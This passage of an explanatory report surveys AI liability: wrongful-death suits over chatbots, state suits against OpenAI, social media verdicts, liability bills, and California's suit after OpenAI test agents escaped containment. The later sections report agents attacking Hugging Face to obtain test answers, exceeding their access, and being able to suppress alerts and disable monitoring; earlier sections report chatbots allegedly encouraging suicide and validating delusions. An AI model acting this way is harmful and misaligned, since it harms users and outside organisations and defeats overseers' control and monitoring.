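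Reporting to the board is useful because directors who have read that the company's controls don't work cannot later claim that nobody told them, and a court or regulator may be able to obtain the report. But at a company whose founder controls most of the votes, as Zuckerberg does at Meta, directors may find it hard to insist on a delay. The companies have not promised to publish the reports, so customers and legislators may learn only that an audit took place. A published summary could state what the auditor examined, which controls failed and whether the company had fixed them, without revealing trade secrets or details that would help attackers.

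If an auditor reports a serious failure in 2027, the accord's published terms do not require the company to delay a release. The company could fix the problem, dispute the finding or replace the auditor. Its legal risk would increase if it kept telling customers that its controls worked, because the audit report would be evidence that it knew otherwise.

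## Lawsuits over harm linked to chatbots

People who believe a chatbot harmed them or a relative can sue its developer without waiting for a regulator or an auditor to act. Since 2024, families have sued Character Technologies and OpenAI over suicides and killings, and nine states have sued OpenAI over similar harms. None of the chatbot cases described below has reached a verdict, but in 2026 juries ruled against social media companies on a similar legal theory.

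### What a claimant must prove

A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of it and resulting harm. Suppose a developer's tests show that a model's safeguards weaken during long conversations, but the developer releases it anyway. If a user harms himself after weeks of such conversations, his family can use the tests as evidence of carelessness. The family must still show that he probably would not have been hurt if the developer had fixed the fault.

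Under strict product liability, a plaintiff must show that a defect or a missing warning caused the injury, but does not have to show that the company was careless. Courts commonly find a design defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits and a practical, safer design was available.

It is uncertain whether product liability covers chatbots, because the law developed around physical goods. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two mushroom pickers who became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia, ruling that the ideas in a book are not a product. The court added that software that fails to do its job might be a product. A chatbot resembles both the book and the software. A family's complaint about bad advice in a reply is similar to the mushroom pickers' claim, so lawyers for the families concentrate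 on how the company designed the software, including its lack of age checks.

### Free speech and platform immunity

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits both bans on speech and court-ordered damages for it. In 1988, for example, a California appeals court rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music. AI developers argue that a chatbot's replies deserve similar protection. Their opponents answer that no person chose the words, so nobody was expressing anything. But users may have a right to receive the replies even if no person wrote them.

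Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, protects online companies from liability for content that someone else provides, such as a dangerous message that a user posts on a social network. It fits a chatbot less well because the developer's own system composes the reply. A developer could argue that the reply draws on other people's writing and on the user's prompt, and this argument would be strongest if the chatbot had only quoted a web page. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it first asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit over a boy's suicide.

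### Suicide, crime and causation

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the causal chain between a defendant's carelessness and the death. They made exceptions when the defendant had caused the person's mental state, or had a duty to prevent the suicide, as a psychiatric hospital does for its patients. Another person's crime also usually breaks the chain unless the defendant could have foreseen it.

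Two rulings by California's supreme court show how much a duty to prevent harm depends on the relationship between the people involved. In 1976 the court held that a psychotherapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. In 1988 it refused to impose a duty to prevent suicide on church counsellors who were not therapists. Some users confide in a chatbot as they would in a therapist, and its developer can analyse the conversations, although a chatbot has no licence and no patients.

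Both sides in these lawsuits can use OpenAI's own figures. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.15 percent of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI can hardly call the danger unforeseeable, but with so many users already at risk, some would have died whatever ChatGPT had told them. A family therefore needs evidence from the person's own conversations, such as replies that discouraged them from seeking help.

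### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the company had designed its characters to seem human and keep children engaged, without adequate protection for those in distress. Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee that chatbots have a memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

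The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, partly on free-speech grounds. On 21 May 2025 she let most of it continue (*District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, a 2025 summary by the law firm Akin Gump). She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, rather than about the ideas its characters expressed. According to a report published by the Free Speech Center, she also let Garcia pursue Google for allegedly helping to develop the technology.

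Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". This left the question open, though some headlines treated it as a finding that chatbots have no free-speech protection. She also allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive the output. She did not decide whether the app was defective or caused the death, because a judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true.

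AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argued that the judge was wrong to doubt that chatbot output was speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, similarly objected that her analysis was cursory and that the First Amendment had defeated comparable claims against other media for decades. These critics have a good point about replies that convey ideas, since readers value a text for what it contains. The point is weaker for age checks or parental controls, which a company could add without changing what its chatbot may discuss with adults.

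No higher court resolved the dispute. As FIRE explains, a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Other judges may follow Conway's reasoning, but they do not have to.

In November 2025, before it settled the lawsuits, Character Technologies stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The lawsuits probably contributed to this change, but legislators and regulators were also pressing the company.

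### Raine v. OpenAI and the coordinated cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August. According to *Raine v. OpenAI*, an encyclopedia article about the case, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his parents. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that their claims include wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.

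The family argues, among other things, that OpenAI could have used a safer design. OpenAI already blocked users who asked for copyrighted material, but allegedly chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm. If the family proves this, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that blocking was impractical. It could still argue that ending a conversation with someone in distress might do more harm than continuing it.

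On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve and acknowledged that existing ones could become less reliable in long conversations. In its formal answer that November, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. It said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had shown signs of risk before he used ChatGPT, and that he had broken its terms of use and got around its safeguards.

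The terms of use are a weak defence if OpenAI could foresee that teenagers would ignore them. The repeated advice to seek help is stronger evidence that the company took some care, but it could also hurt OpenAI because it may show that the software detected the danger many times and continued the conversation anyway.

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a request to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). OpenAI supported the request, and Adam's father opposed it. Coordination lets one judge settle common questions, which saves money and avoids contradictory rulings, but it can delay the cases of the families who sued first.

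By July there were about two dozen cases, some also against Microsoft. The families' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. In August, almost a year after the Raines sued, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the lawyers who will lead the coordinated cases, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). This is the latest reported step for the cases as a group. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law helped file four more cases in October.

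Other cases concern violence against third parties. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Representatives of both estates sued, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid delusions. According to the Daily Journal, the federal complaint argues that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to validate such delusions and put the user's family in danger. It also accuses OpenAI of practising psychology without a licence.

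OpenAI wanted the federal case over Soelberg's suicide to wait for the state case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused because a design that caused the death of Soelberg's mother, Adams, might not have caused Soelberg's, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. His reasoning shows why it is difficult to generalise about causation. A jury might accept that ChatGPT encouraged Soelberg's suspicion of his mother but not that it led him to suicide, or the reverse.

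In a separate federal case in Florida, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. If the case continues, much will depend on what the gunman wrote to ChatGPT and whether OpenAI's monitoring flagged it.

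### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes ten claims and names Altman as a defendant in all but the one for fraudulent misrepresentation.

| Counts | Legal basis | What Florida alleges |
|---|---|---|
| I to IV | Deceptive and unfair trade practices | OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and reliability, used unfair and unconscionable practices, and collected data from children under 13 without parents' consent |
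| V and VI | Negligence and gross negligence | The defendants tested too little and ignored warnings from OpenAI's own scientists |
| VII and VIII | Strict product liability | ChatGPT has a defective design and inadequate warnings |
| IX | Fraudulent misrepresentation | OpenAI falsely told the public that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers |
| X | Public nuisance | The defendants endangered public health and safety |

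Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its trade practices law. A violation can count as wilful if the defendant should have known it was unfair or deceptive, so the state does not have to prove a deliberate lie. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion. The state also wants damages, and court orders to stop misleading claims and the collection of young children's data without parental consent.

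Florida seeks to hold Altman personally liable, alleging that he chose which features to release and launched the GPT-4o model without enough safety review. To prove this, it will need evidence such as messages, meeting minutes or testimony. Altman lives in California, so he could also dispute whether a Florida court has authority over him. Personal liability could deter an executive more than a fine on a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, unless the company or its insurer pays instead.

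The claims about specific safety statements seem stronger than those about design defects or public nuisance, because a court can compare a statement with what the company knew when it published it. One of Florida's arguments for a design defect is that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh all its benefits, which would be much harder to show. The complaint includes human extinction among those dangers, although it is a possible future harm rather than an existing injury in Florida. Public nuisance is also an uncertain basis for suing over a product. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court rejected this use of nuisance law when it overturned a $465 million judgment against an opioid manufacturer.

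Florida is also conducting a criminal investigation. Prosecutors opened it after reviewing conversations between ChatGPT and the Florida State University gunman, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The investigation may not lead to charges, and a conviction would require stronger proof than the civil suit does.

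On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They have the same lawyers and their complaints share long passages, but each state filed in its own courts, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states again mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. They cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it gave its app and its allegedly broken promise to devote more computing power to safety research. Iowa added a count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, the subject of California's later suit.

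Nine state courts may now rule on much the same allegations. This gives the states several chances to win, since a loss in one court would not necessarily end the other cases. But OpenAI could face conflicting orders, which is the problem companies cite when they ask for a single national law.

### The social media trials

Cases over addictive design are the closest test of these theories. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) describes the first, brought by a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM. She said that using social media from childhood had left her addicted and worsened her mental health problems. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in the harm. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million to punish the companies. TikTok and Snap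 had settled before the trial.

Her lawyers avoided Section 230 by focusing on features such as autoplay instead of what other users had posted. Meta and YouTube still questioned whether the evidence included content that the law protects. The judge refused them a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July. If they win on Section 230, the result may matter less for chatbots, whose developers can't as easily blame other people for the content. But the alleged harm from a chatbot often comes from its words, whereas autoplay is separate from the videos it plays, so claimants in chatbot cases still have to answer the argument about free speech.

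New Mexico won a larger sum from Meta over child safety, in a case separate from the $25 billion privacy judgment. In March a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, and in August Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million and required changes to its platforms. AP's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) reports that the changes include better age checks, a cap on minors' hours and limits on how chatbots interact with children. The $942 million total equals about six days of Meta's 2025 profit, and Meta's share price barely moved, so the required changes may matter more to the company than the money. Meta said it would appeal.

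Later that month, less than ten days into a federal trial in Oakland, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, noted that the $17 billion was a fraction of the company's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, explain that Meta guaranteed only $12 billion, or about 22 days' revenue. Meta must pay roughly $5 billion more and tighten its limits on teenagers' use only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar terms. This condition fits the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, since Meta would accept stricter limits if its competitors had them too.

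Meta admitted no wrongdoing, but it accepted an outside auditor that both it and the states must approve. The auditor can examine raw data and internal documents and take its concerns directly to the states. If it finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to fix it. These terms go further than anything published about the White House accord. But the states apparently have to keep the reports confidential, so parents may never see them.

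The settlement did not resolve claims by individuals and school districts. A second Los Angeles trial was due to test some of those claims that autumn, but Meta settled during jury selection, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reported that Snap settled with two plaintiffs the following Monday, so no jury heard the evidence.

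### What internal documents have revealed

Before a trial, each side can make the other hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath, a process called discovery. Regulators have similar powers but often settle before using them fully. When the FTC settled with Facebook for $5 billion in 2019, for example, the commissioners who approved the settlement cited no sworn testimony from Mark Zuckerberg.

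The New Mexico privacy case revealed more about what Zuckerberg knew. Hendricks reported that the judge quoted a private email in which Zuckerberg wanted users to have a chance to change their privacy settings, "but obviously don't encourage it". That instruction could make a public statement that users control their settings misleading.

Discovery can also uncover research that a company had no duty to publish. A court filing made public in November 2025 described a 2020 Meta experiment in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The claimants allege that Meta then ended the research and buried the result. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. Outside scientists could have judged the method themselves if Meta had published the work.

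Evidence from one lawsuit can help start another. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI made public the diary of the company's president, Greg Brockman. Florida's complaint, filed a few weeks later, quotes the diary as evidence that executives had planned to make a profit since 2017. But lawyers choose the passages that help their side, and a diary entry about OpenAI's corporate structure proves little about the safety of a chatbot released years later. The public also learns from discovery only if the documents come out in court. Judges often keep them confidential until then, and they can stay confidential if the case settles.

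### Lawsuits as enforcement

A lawsuit can compensate a family, unlike a fine on the company. But individual awards may be too small to change a large developer's decisions. If 50 families each won $6 million from OpenAI, as KGM did from Meta and YouTube, the total would be $300 million, or less than two days of OpenAI's revenue at its current rate of about $70 billion a year. A developer could owe much more if thousands of people sue, or if a state imposes a penalty for each user.

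Lawsuits are also slow compared with AI development. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and has since replaced it several times, but courts are still at an early stage of deciding whether it was defective. A verdict on an old model may apply to later ones if the fault was inadequate testing or a decision to ignore warnings. Otherwise, the developer can reasonably object that the verdict has little relevance to its current model.

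A grieving family may prefer the guaranteed payment and privacy of a settlement to years of appeals, and settling lets the company avoid a precedent. But the public loses the chance to learn whether the product was dangerous, and other families have to prove their cases from the beginning.

Some harms do not suit private lawsuits. Suppose a chatbot made ten million students slightly worse at reasoning, at a cost of $20 each. The total loss would be $200 million, but no student would sue over $20, and it would be hard for any of them to prove that the chatbot was responsible. A state can bring one case for all of them, as Florida is trying to do, though it still needs evidence of the effect. At the other extreme, a catastrophe could leave the developer unable to pay the damages, and compensation would come too late for those who had died.

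### Bills on developers' liability

Some legislators want to limit developers' liability for the largest harms. In April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would shield frontier developers from liability when their models contributed to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would qualify if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI argued that the bill would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology, and would help avoid rules that differ from state to state. Anthropic opposed the bill.

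Developers have a reasonable case for some protection, because they cannot foresee every crime their customers might commit. But the bill would, strangely, let the family of one person killed through a developer's carelessness sue while barring suits by the families of 100 people killed by the same carelessness. The required reports would also add little work for a large developer, since California already makes it publish similar documents.

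In 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a narrower liability shield, the RISE Act. It would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their AI, provided the developers publish specified information about it. The professional would remain responsible to the patient or client. This makes sense when the professional can spot the error, but less so when the fault is hidden inside the model.

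Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley took the opposite approach that year in the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over defective ones in federal court. The bill would largely settle whether a chatbot is a product, but a constitutional right to free speech would still override it. Neither Senate bill has become law.

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it.

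## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI because agents running on models still in testing had attacked other organisations' computers. The suit differs from those that families and states brought over chatbots, which concerned products that people had used. California officials had decided that SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, did not apply to the main incident. Bonta instead relies on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which cover companies of every kind.

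### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks with reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. Hundreds of agents left the environment meant to contain them and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to their test and had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI says it learned of its agents' role only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

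Much of the evidence that OpenAI could have prevented the attack comes from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company's technical report described several warnings OpenAI had missed or not acted on. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, lists some of these warnings. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed it and resumed testing on 7 July, two days before Hugging Face's logs first show the attack. The software that monitors the models' reasoning was not running on these tests.

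### From a letter to a lawsuit

Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, wrote to OpenAI on 3 August. They told it to preserve every record of the incident, including any notes an agent had left for future versions of itself, as Stan (2026) reported in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*. A company that destroys records after such a notice risks penalties in a later lawsuit. The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to protect employees who reported misconduct and to stop such tests until it could show they were safe, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

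The attorneys general could not enforce the request to stop without going to court. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did pause some work that month, halting one kind of training for two weeks and putting its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August.

On 24 August, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI. He is investigating whether the company's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" broke the state's consumer protection law, Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. OpenAI had mentioned four victims by then. By the end of September, it had notified 100 outside organisations about misconduct by its models in the Hugging Face hack and other incidents, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid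 growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The FTC was also investigating several AI companies at the time. One of its officials called this the first formal US enforcement action over runaway AI agents, according to the Chinese outlet IT之家 (*加州检察长向OpenAI发出传票，调查AI网络安全风险*, 2026). Bonta sued less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena. He is a Democrat, and most of the states behind the August letter vote Republican, so concern about the incident crossed party lines.

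### The 2025 restructuring agreement

California already had unusual leverage over OpenAI because the company began as a nonprofit, and the state's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets there. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public mission as well as shareholders. Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to object, on terms set out in his office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

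| What OpenAI agreed to | What the state gains |
|---|---|
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits | Grounds to challenge a safety decision that directors made for money |
| A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can require precautions and halt releases | A body inside OpenAI that the state can question about a failure |
| Senior managers are available to meet the state every quarter, and OpenAI supplies timely information | Regular access, but no express right to inspect tests |
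| The nonprofit gives 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or mission, or a move out of California | Time to prepare a legal challenge |
| San Francisco's Superior Court settles disputes | A court whose authority OpenAI has accepted |

The agreement sets no fines and does not specifically require OpenAI to report escaped agents. It would also be hard to prove that OpenAI broke it in July. The safety committee oversees model development as well as release, so the tests fell within its role, but outsiders do not know whether anyone told it about the warnings. Its chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that it twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. If engineers decided to resume the tests without asking the board, the state could not easily show that directors had put profit before the mission.

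Bonta's promise not to object depended on OpenAI giving him accurate and complete information. If the company had misdescribed its safety practices in 2025, he could argue that the promise no longer bound him. But reversing the restructuring of a company worth more than $1 trillion would be a drastic response to a badly run test, and a court might refuse to order it. The lawsuit's two claims rest on state statutes instead, and the agreement leaves California free to bring them.

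### What California alleges

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. It also lists 100 unnamed defendants, a common practice that lets the state add people or companies later. Unlike Florida, California has not named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

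Bonta's first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state needs to prove only one of these. "Unlawful" means the practice breaks another law. "Unfair" is vaguer, and California courts have used different tests for it, including whether a practice does more harm than good. "Fraudulent" is broader than ordinary fraud, because the state has to show only that the public was likely to be deceived, not that anyone believed a statement and lost money.

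In the fraud claim, Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. He alleges that it instead deliberately removed protections during testing, used an environment it should have known was flawed, and ignored or missed signs of escape for weeks. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, also called for continuous monitoring that the company allegedly failed to put in place, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The monitoring allegation is probably the strongest part of the case, because a judge can compare a specific promise with OpenAI's records. Removing safeguards is easier to defend, since testers learn little about a model's ability to attack systems if it refuses to try.

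Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua. If both numbers are right, OpenAI had not disclosed about two-thirds of them. This would be less serious if the undisclosed incidents were trivial, such as an agent briefly opening a forbidden web page, but the state says OpenAI has refused to describe them all.

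According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Companies often dispute the scope of a subpoena, and seven weeks is a short time to produce a large set of records, so a limited first response does not prove obstruction. By suing, Bonta can also seek the records through discovery.

The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. Bonta argues that unsafe tests endanger anyone whose computer is connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from them. He cites attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign governments' health databases to show that Hugging Face was not an isolated case. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI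 Agent Breaches* (2026) gives two examples from the complaint. In May and June, OpenAI's agents allegedly uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public software library, and made about 17,000 edits to the website DseWiki.

### How large the penalties could be

The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The total depends on what counts as a violation. The table uses figures from the complaint, except in the last row, which is based on a hypothetical million Californians seeing a misleading assurance. It compares the totals with OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $70 billion.

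| What counts as one violation | Violations | One defendant | Both defendants | Time OpenAI takes to earn the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each admitted loss of control | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 | 3 minutes |
| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million | 26 minutes |
| Each action in that attack | 17,600 | $44 million | $88 million | 11 hours |
| Each Californian who saw a misleading assurance | 1 million | $2.5 billion | $5 billion | 26 days |

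Only the last method produces a sum OpenAI would find hard to ignore, and it has some precedent. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants. The trial judge had counted the company's deceptive communications and imposed $1,250 for each, half the maximum. But the company had aimed its brochures at doctors and patients, whereas few ChatGPT users read a technical safety policy. Bonta would need evidence of how many people saw the assurances.

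Counting each agent's action as a violation seems less natural, because OpenAI made a few decisions about how to run the tests, and the agents then acted thousands of times. The judge must also consider how serious, persistent and wilful the violations were, as well as the defendants' finances.

California also wants OpenAI to return improperly obtained money and give up any profits from the violations. These demands may not add much, because OpenAI was not selling the models it was testing. The state would have to show that careless testing saved the company money or brought later products to market sooner.

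### Why an injunction could matter more

Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta's main aim is to make OpenAI change how it works. A judge could require the company to isolate dangerous tests, monitor all tests, and report every loss of control to the state. The judge could also forbid some tests until OpenAI showed that it had met these conditions, a restriction the fifteen attorneys general had requested in August.

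Such an order could cost OpenAI much more than the penalties. If it delayed a tenth of OpenAI's revenue by three months, $1.75 billion would arrive late, about 20 times the $88 million in the table. It could also cover future models, whereas penalties are for past conduct. An injunction would help protect the public even if no customer had believed OpenAI's assurances.

Under the Unfair Competition Law, the fine for intentionally disobeying an injunction is at most $6,000 per violation. If each day counts as a separate violation, a year of disobedience would bring fines of up to about $2.2 million. Contempt of court is the more serious threat, because a judge can jail individuals who defy an order.

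An order to "test models safely" would be too vague to enforce, but a list of required software could be obsolete within months. The judge could instead specify results, such as no unauthorised access to outside systems, and appoint an independent monitor with access to OpenAI's test records. Meta accepted a similar auditor in its August settlement with the states.

### OpenAI's reply

According to OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, every major AI laboratory has found the same problem, yet the state seems to be targeting OpenAI alone. He said the company took misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from its instructions or goals, seriously. It had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and would keep working with Bonta's office on safety standards for the whole industry. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes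 the company's list of what it has done:

- It published a detailed technical report, and commissioned and published a separate independent one.
- It notified the organisations that its models had affected.
- It strengthened safeguards across its research systems.
- It created a framework for finding and disclosing further cases of misalignment.

OpenAI's new safeguards include more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. OpenAI also says the July incident did not affect its customers' data or its services. It worked with two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, on the independent assessment.

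The claim about other laboratories is partly right, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident the most serious, which could justify suing it first. Showing that other laboratories have the same problem is also a limited legal defence. In a 1932 case, a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking radios even though few tugboats carried them, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. But if no laboratory knew how to contain such agents reliably, OpenAI could more plausibly argue that it had taken reasonable care.

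OpenAI's published reports help it show good faith, but they also gave Bonta much of his evidence. If companies conclude that openness leads to lawsuits, they may publish less. A court could reduce this risk by treating voluntary disclosure as a reason for a lower penalty. OpenAI would have a weaker claim to a lower penalty if the state proved that the company disclosed 27 incidents and withheld more than 50.

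Duball cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly giving confidential information to independent evaluators. One of the three confirmed having been OpenAI's contact with METR and Redwood Research for the review of the incident. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its rules. The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators, though they do not show that the independent report was wrong.

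### What the court must decide

OpenAI could argue that an internal test is not a business practice that affects consumers. The state has a good answer, because the Unfair Competition Law is not limited to sales, and OpenAI develops and tests models in order to sell products. The fraud claim partly avoids the problem, since OpenAI made its safety assurances in public, but a judge may find some of those assurances too vague to deceive anyone.

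OpenAI could also argue that legislators considered the dangers of frontier AI when they chose what SB 53 requires companies to report, and that Bonta is using a general law to impose duties they left out. California's supreme court held in 1999 that the Unfair Competition Law cannot be used against conduct that another law clearly permits. It also held that a law does not permit conduct merely by failing to prohibit it. SB 53 does not authorise companies to let their agents attack others, so this defence looks weak.

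The nuisance claim is less certain. Public nuisance traditionally concerned shared resources such as roads and rivers, whereas Hugging Face's servers are private property. OpenAI could argue that an attack on many private computers interferes only with private rights. But California courts have interpreted nuisance broadly. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a ruling that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for private homes while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta can similarly argue that the public has a shared interest in a secure internet. He has less direct evidence of injury than the lead paint plaintiffs had, because lead was known to poison children, while most internet users have felt no effect from OpenAI's tests.

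A court orders a company to end a nuisance only if the danger continues, so the outcome of this claim could depend on OpenAI's new safeguards. The state will point to OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI can reply that it found and reported the problem itself.

The judge must also decide how far OpenAI is responsible for attacks that nobody at the company ordered. Under California law, OpenAI cannot use its agents' autonomy as a defence, but it can argue that it could not have foreseen the attack. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The advice of 27 June and the decision to resume testing on 7 July seem to support him, though the staff involved may not have understood what they were seeing.

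Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Defendants in California usually have 30 days to respond to a complaint, and OpenAI may begin by asking the judge to dismiss the case. News coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no formal response from OpenAI and no ruling. If the case reaches trial, a judge will probably decide it without a jury, because California's supreme court ruled in 2020 that companies have no right to one when the state seeks penalties and an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law.
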